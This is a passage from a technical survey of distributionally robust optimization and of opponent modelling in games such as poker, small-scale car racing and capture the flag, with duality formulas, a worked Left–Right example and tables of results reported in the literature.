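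With 14 Lefts in 20 moves and a KL radius of 0.05, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the KL constraint is about 3.1. The reweighting multiplies the probability of Left by 0.79 and that of Right by 1.50, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.55. Reply A is then worth about 0.10, half as much as B. The robust choice changes from A to B when the radius exceeds about 0.023.

The first term of the formula, −λ log Z_λ, is the certain payment that someone with exponential utility and risk aversion 1/λ would accept in place of the gamble. A learner that guards against a wrong distribution therefore behaves much like one that treats the distribution as correct but is risk-averse.

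The KL formula fails in two cases. If the radius exceeds −log p, where p is the share of samples with the lowest payoff (a threshold of 1.2 in the example), the worst distribution puts all its probability on those samples and the learner ignores the rest. The more serious case is a nominal model under which losses have a heavy-tailed continuous distribution, such as a lognormal. Z_λ is then infinite for every λ, and the worst case is infinitely bad at any positive radius. This doesn't show up in a finite sample, because the sample average is always finite, but the result then depends heavily on the few largest losses in the data.

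Kuhn and colleagues prove the same kind of formula for the whole family of φ-divergences, which measure distance by the average of a convex function φ of the ratio q/p̂. Their formula has a second unknown, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For KL, χ² and total variation, one of the two unknowns can be solved for by hand.

### χ²: mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

For the χ² divergence the algebra is short enough to skip the price. Write q = p̂(1 + u), where u is the relative change in each outcome's probability. The changes must average zero under p̂, and the χ² divergence is the average of u². The payoff changes by the covariance of u and f, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this covariance is at least −√(ρ Var f). Hence

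$$\min_{q\,:\,\chi^2(q,\hat p_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}[f]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p_N}(f)},$$

as long as the worst u does not push any probability below zero. The worst distribution changes each weight in proportion to how far the payoff lies from the average.

Reply A has an estimated mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84. At a χ² radius of 0.05, its worst-case mean is 0.4 − √(0.05 × 0.84), or about 0.195, so reply B, which gives 0.2 with certainty, is slightly better in the worst case.

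The condition on u matters. Imagine a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so that its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 3. At ρ = 0.2 the formula values the ticket at −0.34, and a learner who relied on it would refuse a ticket that can never lose money. The error comes from a negative "probability" of winning. The true worst case is 0, which nature reaches at ρ = 0.11 by removing the win altogether. In general the formula is exact only for ρ up to Var(f)/(f_max − mean)², where f_max is the highest observed payoff. Beyond that, the learner needs a one-dimensional search:

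$$\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}\left[(\eta-f)_+^2\right]}\right\},$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues print this formula without the positive part. It then reduces to the mean minus √(ρ Var f) at every radius, and can be too pessimistic at large ones.

Kuhn and colleagues show that, for bounded losses and a small radius, any smooth φ-divergence, not only χ², gives the same variance penalty up to a constant factor and smaller terms. For KL the penalty is √(2ρ Var f), which is exact at every radius when the payoff is linear in a normally distributed outcome. The worst distribution is then the same normal curve shifted towards lower payoffs. Subtracting a variance penalty directly is a bad substitute for taking the worst case over a set of distributions. Besides the problem with lottery tickets, it can make the optimization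 NP-hard even when the loss is convex in the decision, whereas the worst case keeps the convexity.

### Total variation: from the best outcomes to the worst

In a total variation ball of radius ρ, nature moves probability ρ from the outcomes with the highest payoffs to the outcome with the lowest. For reply A, this moves probability from Left to Right. Each unit of probability moved lowers A's mean payoff by two, so its worst-case mean is 0.4 − 2ρ, and the choice switches to B, as before, once ρ exceeds 0.1.

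The dual formula, which Xu and colleagues use, is

$$\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}\left[(\eta-f)_+\right]-\rho\,(\eta-f_{\min})_+\right\},$$

where f_min is the lowest possible payoff. The expression is made of straight pieces that meet at f_min and the observed payoffs, so its maximum lies at one of these points. In practice the learner sorts the payoffs and moves the probability directly, which makes this the cheapest of the sets.

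With only two outcomes, the sets look alike because each is an interval around p = 0.7. They differ when there are more outcomes. Suppose a policy has earned 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, for an average of 2, and each set's radius is chosen so that the worst-case average is 1.4.

| Payoff | Observed | Worst, KL (ρ = 0.092) | Worst, χ² (ρ = 0.18) | Worst, total variation (ρ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
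| 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The worst distribution in a KL or χ² ball shifts probability across all observed payoffs, while the worst one in a total variation ball leaves the probabilities of the middle payoffs unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an older survey with the same main title as Kuhn and colleagues' work, names two further differences. "Suppressing" means that an observed outcome gets probability zero, and "popping" means that an unobserved one gets positive probability. Total variation does both, whereas KL and χ² balls cannot pop outcomes. The χ² ball suppresses outcomes at larger radii, and the KL ball does so only when it puts all the probability on the lowest observed payoff.

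According to *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023), the worst distribution in a φ-divergence ball needs no outcomes besides the samples and those with the lowest possible payoff, so popping only has to add those worst outcomes. A learner that uses total variation therefore needs to know the lowest possible payoff, f_min, but nothing else about unseen outcomes. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinitely bad at any positive radius. One repair is to admit only distributions on the observed outcomes, which replaces f_min with the lowest observed payoff but removes the protection against unseen outcomes.

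### Wasserstein sets: moving each sample at a price

In a Wasserstein ball, the price applies to distance travelled. The dual is

$$\min_{q\,:\,W(q,\hat p_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{-\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{z}\left[f(z)+\lambda\|z-z_i\|\right]\right\},$$

where z₁, …, z_N are the samples. Nature looks at each sample separately and asks whether a worse outcome nearby is worth the fare. At a high price it leaves every sample in place, and at a price of zero it moves them all to the worst outcome there is. The best λ is the price at which nature just uses up its budget of ρ. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for any positive radius if the payoff never jumps upwards at a limit point, a mild condition that every continuous payoff meets.

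If Left and Right lie one unit apart, moving a Left to Right lowers A's payoff by 2, so nature moves Lefts when the penalty λ is below 2 and is indifferent when λ is exactly 2. Setting λ = 2 gives 0.4 − 2ρ, the same value as with total variation.

A stricter variant, the ∞-Wasserstein ball, limits how far each sample can move to ρ, rather than only their average movement. The worst-case payoff is then the lowest payoff within distance ρ of each sample, averaged over the samples. Adversarial training, which trains neural networks on inputs slightly altered to fool them, optimises the same quantity.

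### When robustness is a penalty on steepness

The dual also gives the bound ρL from the previous section, for a payoff that changes by at most L per unit of distance. At a price of L, no move is worth its fare and each inner minimum is just the payoff at the sample, so

$$\min_{q\,:\,W(q,\hat p_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}[f]-\rho L.$$

The right-hand side is the plug-in value minus a penalty on steepness. Statisticians have long used such penalties, called regularisation, to reduce overfitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn discovered the connection between regularisation and Wasserstein sets.

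The two sides are equal when the loss (the negative of the payoff) is convex and the outcomes range over the whole space. A convex loss keeps its steepest slope, or comes arbitrarily close to it, all the way out to infinity. Moving a share s of the probability a distance ρ/s in the steepest direction therefore approaches equality as s shrinks towards zero. Usually no single distribution attains the minimum, because the worst case is a limit in which ever smaller amounts of probability move ever farther away. The robust value is still useful, but the "worst distribution" is not a forecast of what the environment might do.

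In portfolio choice, for example, θ contains the shares of wealth in each asset and z contains the returns, so the payoff is θᵀz and its steepness is the length of θ. Putting all the money in one asset gives a length of 1, while splitting it equally over ten assets gives 0.32. A larger radius increases the penalty on this length, and so moves the investor towards an equal split.

Outside these conditions, the penalty may be too large. In the Left–Right game it is exact up to ρ = 0.7, where nature has turned every Left into a Right. Past that point, the worst case stays at −1 while the penalty keeps growing. The steepness L may also be hard to find. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for some convex losses. If the Wasserstein distance is based on squared distances, the loss is smooth and the radius is small, the penalty is approximately ρ times the root-mean-square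 slope at the samples, which is easier to estimate than the steepest slope anywhere.

In decision processes, the equality becomes a one-sided bound. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a separate transition model from each of n recorded episodes and place a Wasserstein ball around the resulting collection of models. They prove that the robust value of a policy is at least its average value over the n models, minus the radius times a constant. The learner can therefore compute a guarantee without searching for a worst case. However, the only explicit upper bound they give on the constant grows like 1/(1 − γ)² and is the same for all policies. Using it subtracts the same number from every policy's average value, which gives each policy a guarantee but leaves their ranking unchanged.

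### One constraint for every outcome

The Wasserstein dual has one unknown price, but each trial price requires N inner searches over the outcomes. Giving each inner minimum its own variable s_i turns the problem into

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0,\;s}\;-\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i\le f(z)+\lambda\|z-z_i\|\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every outcome } z.$$

If there are K outcomes, this is a linear program with at most N × K constraints besides λ ≥ 0, which an ordinary solver can handle. If the outcomes are continuous, the program has infinitely many constraints and is called semi-infinite. Exchange methods for such problems start with a few constraints and add violated ones as they find them.

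Kuhn and colleagues show that the infinite list can be reformulated exactly as a finite convex program when the loss is the maximum of finitely many pieces, each concave in the outcome. The inner search then splits into one convex problem for each sample and piece, with no false minima where a solver could get stuck. This covers piecewise linear losses, including many in inventory and portfolio problems. They report that no exact reformulation is available for more general losses. A neural network's loss is usually neither convex nor piecewise concave in its input, so a solver may miss the worst point. If it does, the learner overestimates the robust value and may treat a policy as safer than it is.

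Moment sets have the same difficulty. If the learner knows only the average outcome, the dual problem is to find the straight line that is highest at that average while staying at or below the payoff at every outcome. This again means one constraint per outcome. In the previous section's bet, which pays 1 if an opponent's number is 5, a line that is at or below zero at 4 and 6 cannot be above zero at 5, so the worst case is 0.

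### Samples that arrive one at a time

All these methods start from a finished sample. If observations keep coming, the learner could solve the whole problem again after each one, but the cost adds up. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, analyse a cheaper procedure in which an adversary and a learner alternate. Each round has four steps:

1. A new sample arrives, and the centre of the Wasserstein ball moves to the updated empirical distribution.
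2. The adversary finds a distribution in the ball that is nearly the worst for the learner's current decision.
3. The learner takes one small step in the direction that reduces its expected loss under that distribution. If the step leads outside the permitted decisions, it goes to the nearest permitted one.
4. The learner updates the running average of its decisions, which is the procedure's output.

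The method's components already existed, but its guarantee is new. The guarantee compares the averaged decision with the best robust decision for a ball of the same radius around the true distribution. Because the radius stays fixed as data accumulate, the method protects against a changed environment rather than sampling error.

For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the excess worst-case loss after N samples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

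$$\frac{3GD}{2\sqrt N}+\frac{2L}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}W(\hat p_n,p)+C\,GD\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{N}}+e.$$

Here D is the diameter of the set of decisions, G is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the decision, L is the steepness of the loss in the outcome at the best robust decision, and C is a constant that depends on the number of decision variables. The first term is the error from taking single steps instead of solving each problem fully. The second is the average distance between the empirical and true distributions, the third covers chance fluctuations, and e is the adversary's error. The bound does not depend explicitly on the radius, and much steeper losses at other decisions do not weaken it.

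Because of the second term, the bound again shrinks slowly in high dimensions. For outcomes with d ≥ 3 coordinates, it shrinks roughly like N^(−1/d), no faster than the empirical distribution approaches the true one. The version with squared distances shrinks even more slowly in low dimensions, at about N^(−1/4). The method also requires the loss to be convex in the decision and to be the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the outcome. The explicit rates also require thin tails, and for squared distances this condition excludes even the normal distribution.

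Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee tested the squared-distance version on an inventory problem where a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. In 200 simulated streams, the excess worst-case loss fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to about 0.000006 after 10,000. Processing one stream took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for repeatedly solving the full robust problem and 0.004 seconds for an online plug-in learner. Demand was a single number with five possible values, so the test does not address the dimension problem.

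They also ran both online learners on bike rental records from 2012, training on January to September and testing on October to December. The robust learner's worst-case profit was 59% higher than the plug-in learner's, which is unsurprising because only the robust learner was optimising it. Its average profit on the test data was 2.4% lower (0.485 against 0.497), although the largest gap during the run was 18.4%. The change of season between training and testing did not make the robust decision more profitable.

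## Answering an opponent whose play has been seen only a few times

The opponent in the Left–Right game has a single decision to make, and 20 observed moves are useful evidence about it. Much of the research on answering an opponent from a record of past play uses poker, where players face an enormous number of situations and most of them appear rarely or never in the record. The record may also be short. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) point out in *Bayes' Bluff* that a match against a human may last no more than two or three hundred hands.

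### Gain and exploitability

The plug-in method estimates the opponent's strategy and plays a best response to the estimate. The opposite extreme is to ignore the record and play an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the learner an average payoff of at least v, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, stress that equilibrium play has no such justification in other games.

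Two numbers describe any strategy σ between these extremes:

$$\text{gain}(\sigma,\tau)=u(\sigma,\tau)-v,\qquad \text{exploitability}(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau'}u(\sigma,\tau'),$$

where u(σ, τ) is the learner's average payoff when it plays σ and the opponent plays τ. The gain is what the learner wins from this particular opponent beyond the value of the game. The exploitability is how far below that value the most damaging opponent could push it.

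Suppose the Left–Right game is zero-sum. Reply B guarantees 0.2 and no mixture of A and B guarantees more, so v is 0.2 and B is the equilibrium strategy. B has zero gain and zero exploitability. Against an opponent with p = 0.7, A has a gain of 0.2. Its exploitability is 1.2, because it gets −1 against an opponent who always plays Right.

The simplest compromise is to toss a biased coin before each game to choose between the two replies. A learner who plays A with probability x has a gain of 0.2x and an exploitability of 1.2x, so halving the exploitability also halves the gain. No compromise is better when there are only two replies. In larger games, a learner can often remove most of the exploitability and keep most of the gain.

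### How a best response fails

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the weakness of best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 10¹⁸ states, so they grouped similar hands and worked in an abstract game with 6.45 billion states. They typically recorded five million hands played by an opponent program, counted how often it folded, called or raised in each abstract situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. For situations that never came up, they assumed the opponent would always call.

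Winnings were measured in millibets, or thousandths of a bet, per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. If two players differ by 10 millibets per hand, it takes over a million hands to be 95% certain which is better.

Each of the seven best responses beat the program it was designed for, and most lost to most of the other programs. A60 is weak enough to lose 2,170 millibets per hand to its own best response, yet it beat the other six best responses. Small differences between opponents also mattered. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm, run for different lengths of time. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets per hand from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239.

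### An opponent who follows the model most of the time

The restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced, allows for a model that is only partly right:

1. The learner estimates a model of the opponent's strategy and chooses a weight c between 0 and 1.
2. It sets up a modified game in which a hidden coin toss precedes each hand. With probability c the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise it may play however it likes.
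3. It computes an equilibrium of the modified game and uses its own half of that equilibrium in the real one.

Setting c = 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting c = 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy. The learner cannot see how the coin lands, so it needs one strategy that does well either way. Existing equilibrium solvers can handle the modified game, and computing each poker response took less than a day on a single processor. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot later found that sampling parts of the game tree speeds up learning in smaller games (*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, 2011).

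Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less wins more against the model. Let σ be the restricted response, ε its exploitability and τ̂ the model. In the equilibrium of the modified game, the free part of the opponent's play hurts σ as much as possible, so σ earns

$$c\,u(\sigma,\hat\tau)+(1-c)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy σ′ with exploitability at most ε earns at least c u(σ′, τ̂) + (1 − c)(v − ε) against the same opponent. Since σ is a best response to that opponent, σ′ cannot earn more than σ in total, so u(σ, τ̂) ≥ u(σ′, τ̂). The result holds for winnings against the model, which may differ from winnings against the real opponent.

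The method solves a robust problem like those in the previous sections. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the model, with weight c, and any other strategy, with weight 1 − c. Statisticians call this a contamination set, and it lies inside a total variation ball of radius 1 − c. With 14 Lefts in 20 moves, the lowest p in the set is 0.7c, so the worst case for A is 1.4c − 1. The learner chooses A if c is above 6/7, or about 0.86. At c = 6/7 the lowest p is 0.6, which is also where the robust choice changed for the other sets.

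In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose c for each opponent so that the response could be exploited for about 100 millibets per hand in the abstract game. The table gives winnings in the full game. The averages cover the seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy.

| Opponent | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Equilibrium against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
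|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

The cap on exploitability greatly reduced winnings against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but had almost no effect against the three S programs. The restricted response can even beat the "best" response, as it did against S1239, because the "best" response is only best against the model in the abstract game. The equilibrium strategy averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses. A restricted response is therefore worth having if its model roughly fits the opponent, but it did not clearly improve on equilibrium play against an arbitrary member of this group.

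A learner can also prepare several responses and choose among them during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave a selection algorithm four responses and had it play 1,000-hand matches, including some against two competition programs that others had developed. When choosing among restricted responses, the algorithm won more from these two programs than the equilibrium strategy did, but it did poorly when choosing among best responses.

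### Trusting the model only where there are data

A single weight c is a crude measure of trust in the model, because the model is much more accurate for some decisions than for others. A record of poker hands contains many observations of the first betting decision but few of any particular decision late in a hand.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed how much harm this can do. Their opponent was a slightly too aggressive program that a perfect response could beat by at most 28 millibets per game. With a million observed games, raising c increased the winnings against the model, but high values of c reduced the winnings against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising c made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. A million games that the program played against itself were useless, because its style of play kept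 it out of many situations, and the model defaulted to "always call" there. Games against a simple player who never folds provided useful data.

The data-biased response replaces c by a separate weight for each decision point. If the learner has observed the opponent there n times, the opponent must follow the observed frequencies with a probability that depends on n, and may otherwise do as it likes. At a decision point with no observations the weight is zero, so the learner prepares for the worst there and needs no default model. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules, each with an adjustable maximum:

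- full weight after one observation
- full weight after ten observations
- a weight that rises in a straight line over the first ten observations
- a weight of n/(n + s), with s = 1.

The first rule still overfitted. It uses no default model, so the cause must have been the observed frequencies, which are unreliable after one or two observations. The other three did not overfit even with the maximum weight set to 1. Johanson and Bowling tested the straight-line rule with 100 to a million games. With 100 or 1,000 games, it gained very little over equilibrium play, but it also became only marginally more exploitable as long as the maximum weight was below 1. It also produced useful, though weaker, responses from the self-play records.

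Separate weights also give the opponent a new chance at each decision to deviate from the model and play the worst case. Suppose every weight is 0.9 and a hand requires four decisions from the opponent. The probability that the opponent follows the model throughout the hand is 90% under the restricted Nash response, but 0.9⁴, or 66%, under the data-biased response.

The fourth rule has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a Bayesian's prior is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to s, so that it is worth s imaginary observations. After n real observations, the estimate puts weight n/(n + s) on the observed frequencies and s/(n + s) on the prior guess. If the prior guess could be anything, the possible estimates are exactly the strategies that the data-biased response allows the opponent. Johanson and Bowling conclude that their response maximises the expected payoff under the worst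 prior worth at most s observations.

### Confidence intervals when some cards stay hidden

Both methods assume the learner sees the opponent's cards after every hand. In real poker, players show their cards only if nobody folds. A model built from those hands alone is biased, since a player who folds weak cards mostly shows strong ones.

Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, use the record of play to rule out opponent strategies that do not fit it, rather than relying on a single model of the opponent. They compute a confidence interval for the probability of each combination of the learner's cards and a sequence of bets, which the learner can always see. They compute another interval for each way a hand can end with both players showing their cards. They use Wilson score intervals, a standard approximation for proportions that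 is narrower than Hoeffding's. Each interval becomes a pair of linear constraints on the opponent's strategy, and the ambiguity set contains the strategies that satisfy all of them.

To find the learner's best strategy against this set, Davis and colleagues adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, in which two simulated players repeatedly shift towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. As in the duality argument of the previous section, each constraint is replaced by a penalty on the simulated opponent, which increases whenever the opponent breaks that constraint. After T rounds, the learner's average strategy is within an error of order 1/√T of the best one.

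The method was tested in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. With 99% confidence intervals, the learner did better than equilibrium play after fewer than 100 observed games on average, and in all ten runs after fewer than 200. Lower confidence levels gave poor and erratic results with so few games, but the learner improved faster as it observed more. At every confidence level, its winnings approached those of a best response to the opponent's true strategy.

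Johanson and colleagues' five million hands are not comparable to these 100 games, because Leduc hold'em is much smaller than Texas hold'em. Also, a 99% interval for each quantity does not make a 99% confidence set. A hundred independent intervals would all hold only 37% of the time. Davis and colleagues found that their constraints usually contradicted one another slightly, so no strategy satisfied them all. Their algorithm therefore minimizes the total violation, but the ambiguity set then has no stated probability of containing the true strategy.

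For the Left–Right opponent, the methods correspond to the following sets after 14 Lefts in 20 moves.

| Method | Range of p | Worst payoff of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the estimate | 0.70 | 0.40 | A |
| Data-biased response, s = 1 | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.33 | A |
| Restricted Nash response, c = 0.9 | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.26 | A |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.48 to 0.85 | −0.04 | B |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 to 1 | −1 | B |

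The data-biased set is surprisingly narrow, because its width is 1/(N + 1) while sampling error shrinks only like 1/√N. If p is 0.7, a set built from 20 moves contains p only 19% of the time. Its lower end would match that of the Hoeffding interval only if s were about 15. The rule with s = 1 worked well in the poker tests, but it protects against a badly chosen prior worth one observation, not against an unlucky sample.

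### Which of several policies is the opponent using?

Sometimes the learner has a list of policies that the opponent might be following. The ambiguity set then contains probability distributions over that list.

In *FormulaZero*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to racing one-tenth-scale cars. Racing teams keep their strategies secret, so the researchers created the list of opponents themselves. Each candidate driver combines a neural network that proposes paths with a set of weights for judging them, such as how much to penalise sharp turns. In simulation, candidates raced against copies of themselves. A random search favoured short lap times but also kept slower candidates to avoid settling on a single style. It ended with 160 fast drivers, from which the researchers chose ten that differed as much as possible.

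During a race, the car holds a belief, meaning a probability for each of these ten prototypes. It repeats three steps:

1. It compares the opponent's recent movements with what each prototype would probably have done, and shifts the belief towards those that fit.
2. It draws eight prototypes at random from the belief and estimates how each of its own possible paths would turn out against them.
3. It scores each path by its expected cost under the worst distribution in a χ² ball around the drawn sample, and takes the path with the lowest score.

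Drawing only eight keeps the calculation within the 100 milliseconds or so that the car has for each decision.

Sinha and colleagues ran 400 simulated races for each setting, 40 against each prototype. They measured danger by how often the cars were less than half a second from a collision at their current speeds.

| Radius ρ | Less than 0.5 s from collision | Races won, fixed belief | Races won, updated belief |
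|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 1.6 | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 3.2 | 5.4% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

Caution made the races safer but reduced the car's wins by about a sixth, a loss that disappeared when the car updated its belief about the opponent. The radius was constant throughout, so the car must have become bolder for another reason. With eight equally weighted draws, a χ² radius of 7 or more admits every distribution over them, so at ρ = 8 the car plans for the worst of the eight. Once the belief settles on one prototype, most of the draws are the same driver, and the worst is no longer very different from the average. The belief settled within about 15 seconds in simulation and took around four times as many observations on the real cars.

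The collision figures come from races in which neither car updated its belief. Sinha and colleagues themselves say that updating makes the car more aggressive, so the figures do not show that the updating car was as safe as the cautious one.

The car may face an opponent who is not on the list. Against two hand-designed drivers, with 180 races each, the cautious car with updating won 72% and 74%. Without updating it won 48% and 57%, and the car with almost no caution or updating won 63% and 49%. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a belief that never fully settles keeps the car prepared for surprises, but two opponents are too few to confirm this.

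Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) use a population during training instead of during play. They train simulated robots alongside adversaries that learn to disturb the robots' motion. A robot trained against a single adversary often remained vulnerable to new ones. Drawing the adversary for each training run at random from a population produced more robust policies, including under conditions outside the training set. The resulting policy is fixed and has to work against every opponent, so it can't use what it observes about a particular one, as the racing car does, but it also needs no time to identify its opponent.

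### Opponents who change or pretend

All these sets come from past play, but an opponent may change strategy. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player who starts very conservatively, waits for the learner to adjust, and then turns aggressive. This may be a deliberate trap, or the player may have had a run of poor cards and then decided to exploit the resulting reputation for caution. Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed, but they call this assumption unrealistic and leave opponents who learn or deceive for later work.

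In the Left–Right game, the opponent loses nothing by setting such a trap, because reply B gives the learner 0.2 against either move. Suppose the opponent plays Left 70% of the time for 1,000 rounds while the learner watches and plays B. The learner then switches to A, and the opponent switches to Right. A plug-in learner that keeps counting all past moves takes 167 rounds to return to B and ends up 200 points worse off than if it had kept playing B. A learner that plays A only while the whole 95% Hoeffding interval for the probability of Left lies above 0.6 takes 92 rounds and loses 110 points. The interval reduces the loss only because it sets a slightly stricter condition for playing A. It does not bound what the opponent will do next, and more observations before the switch would have made the loss larger.

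The restricted Nash response offers some protection because its exploitability is known and limits its losses against any opponent. A response with an exploitability of 100 millibets per hand loses at most 100 millibets per hand relative to the value of the game, even if the model is completely wrong. For the poker programs, this limit applies to the abstract game, and losses in the full game may be larger. The intervals of Davis and colleagues provide no such limit. As the record grows, their learner approaches a best response and its full exploitability.

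Ganzfried and Sun object that the restricted response is too pessimistic, because it assumes that any deviation from the model is the most harmful one possible. They prefer to consider opponents close to the model, and show that if no payoff exceeds M in absolute value and the opponent has K moves, an error of less than ε/(MK) in each move's probability changes the expected payoff by less than ε. This approach deals well with sampling error, but it does not help against an opponent who sets a trap, because that opponent will not stay close to the model.

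### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Another reply is to let the permitted exploitability depend on the results so far, an approach that Ganzfried and Sandholm call safe exploitation. The learner keeps an account k that starts at zero. In each round it picks, from the strategies with an exploitability of at most k, the one that does best against its model. After seeing the opponent's move a, it updates the account:

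$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v.$$

The strategy σ_t earns at least v − k_t, so the account never falls below zero. Over the whole match, the learner's expected winnings are therefore at least the value of the game times the number of rounds, even against an opponent who planned the trap from the start. The account uses expected payoffs, averaged over the learner's own random choices, so that a lucky win is not counted as a mistake by the opponent.

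This guarantee can be of very little use. In the Left–Right game, B earns 0.2 against both moves, so the account stays at zero and the learner can never try A. The same happens in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy breaks even against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Safe exploitation is possible only in games where equilibrium play already profits from the opponent's mistakes. Suppose B earned 0.3 against Left. The value would still be 0.2, and each Left would add 0.1 to the account. After 14 Lefts the account would hold 1.4, enough to cover one round of A, whose exploitability is 1.2. If the opponent then played Right, the account would fall to 0.2 and the learner would have to return mostly to B.

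### Bayesian models and minimax regret

Southey and colleagues compute a posterior distribution over the opponent's strategies in poker, and handle folded hands by adding up the probabilities of all the cards the opponent might have held. Responding optimally to this posterior does not make the learner cautious. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the expected payoff against a distribution over strategies equals the payoff against the average of those strategies, so the Bayesian best response is a best response to a single strategy and can be as exploitable as any other. In the Left–Right game, it is reply A, the most exploitable reply available.

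The Bayesian approach is more useful for representing changes in an opponent's strategy. Southey and colleagues suggest priors that describe how the strategy might shift during a match. A learner could, for instance, assign some probability to a weakness being a trap. The protection then depends on how accurate that probability is, and play recorded before the opponent exploits the trap contains no evidence about whether there is one. Ganzfried and Sun note that the learner can also combine a Bayesian model with a restricted response.

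In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) argue for changing the objective. They study games such as capture the flag, in which one team searches for a flag whose location only the other team knows. The searchers start with a belief about the location, which their opponents may anticipate. With three possible locations, the searchers might believe the probabilities are 60%, 10% and 30% when they are actually 0%, 5% and 95%. A total variation ball around the belief would need a radius of 0.65 to include the true probabilities, and a ball that large would retain little of the information in the original belief.

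Aggarwal and How therefore minimise regret, the difference between what the searchers could have earned had they known the location (the informed payoff) and what they do earn. A strategy with a maximum regret of r comes within r of the informed payoff on average, however the locations are distributed. Hard locations have a low informed payoff too, so they do not dominate the decision as they would in an ordinary worst case. In a refined version, any group of locations with a total probability of at most δ under the original belief must stay at or below δ, while the remaining probability may move freely. In their experiments, this version had a substantially better worst case across flag locations than strategies that maximise expected payoff under the original belief.

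Their uncertainty concerns hidden facts rather than sampled moves, but the Left–Right game still illustrates the difference between minimising regret and maximising the worst payoff. Suppose the opponent either always plays Left or always plays Right. A learner who plays A with probability x has a regret of 0.8(1 − x) against the first type and 1.2x against the second. The maximum regret is lowest at x = 0.4, where both are 0.48. This learner averages 0.52 against Left and −0.28 against Right, whereas a learner who maximises the worst payoff plays B and gets 0.2 against both. Minimising regret thus gives up the guaranteed 0.2 for a higher payoff against the weaker opponent. Aggarwal and How acknowledge that their guarantee does not imply a higher worst-case payoff than the usual robust solution. Their refined version still relies on a fixed set, which excludes any opponent who uses a supposedly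 rare location with a probability above δ.

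## Tuning the rules of a game from sampled play

In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that players who each pursue their own interest produce a good result for the group. A regulator who prices radio spectrum does this by setting the rules under which telecom firms compete, whereas a poker player takes the rules as given and looks for a good reply to the opponent. In the method of Snow and Krishnamurthy, who published a first version in 2024, the designer must rely only on the players' actions.

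### Four firms and a price

In their spectrum example, each firm i chooses a transmission power $a_i$ and has the utility

$$f^i_\phi(a)=v_i\log\left(1+\frac{a_i}{\sigma^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ji}a_j}\right)-\Big(\phi^0+\phi^1\sum_j a_j\Big)a_i .$$

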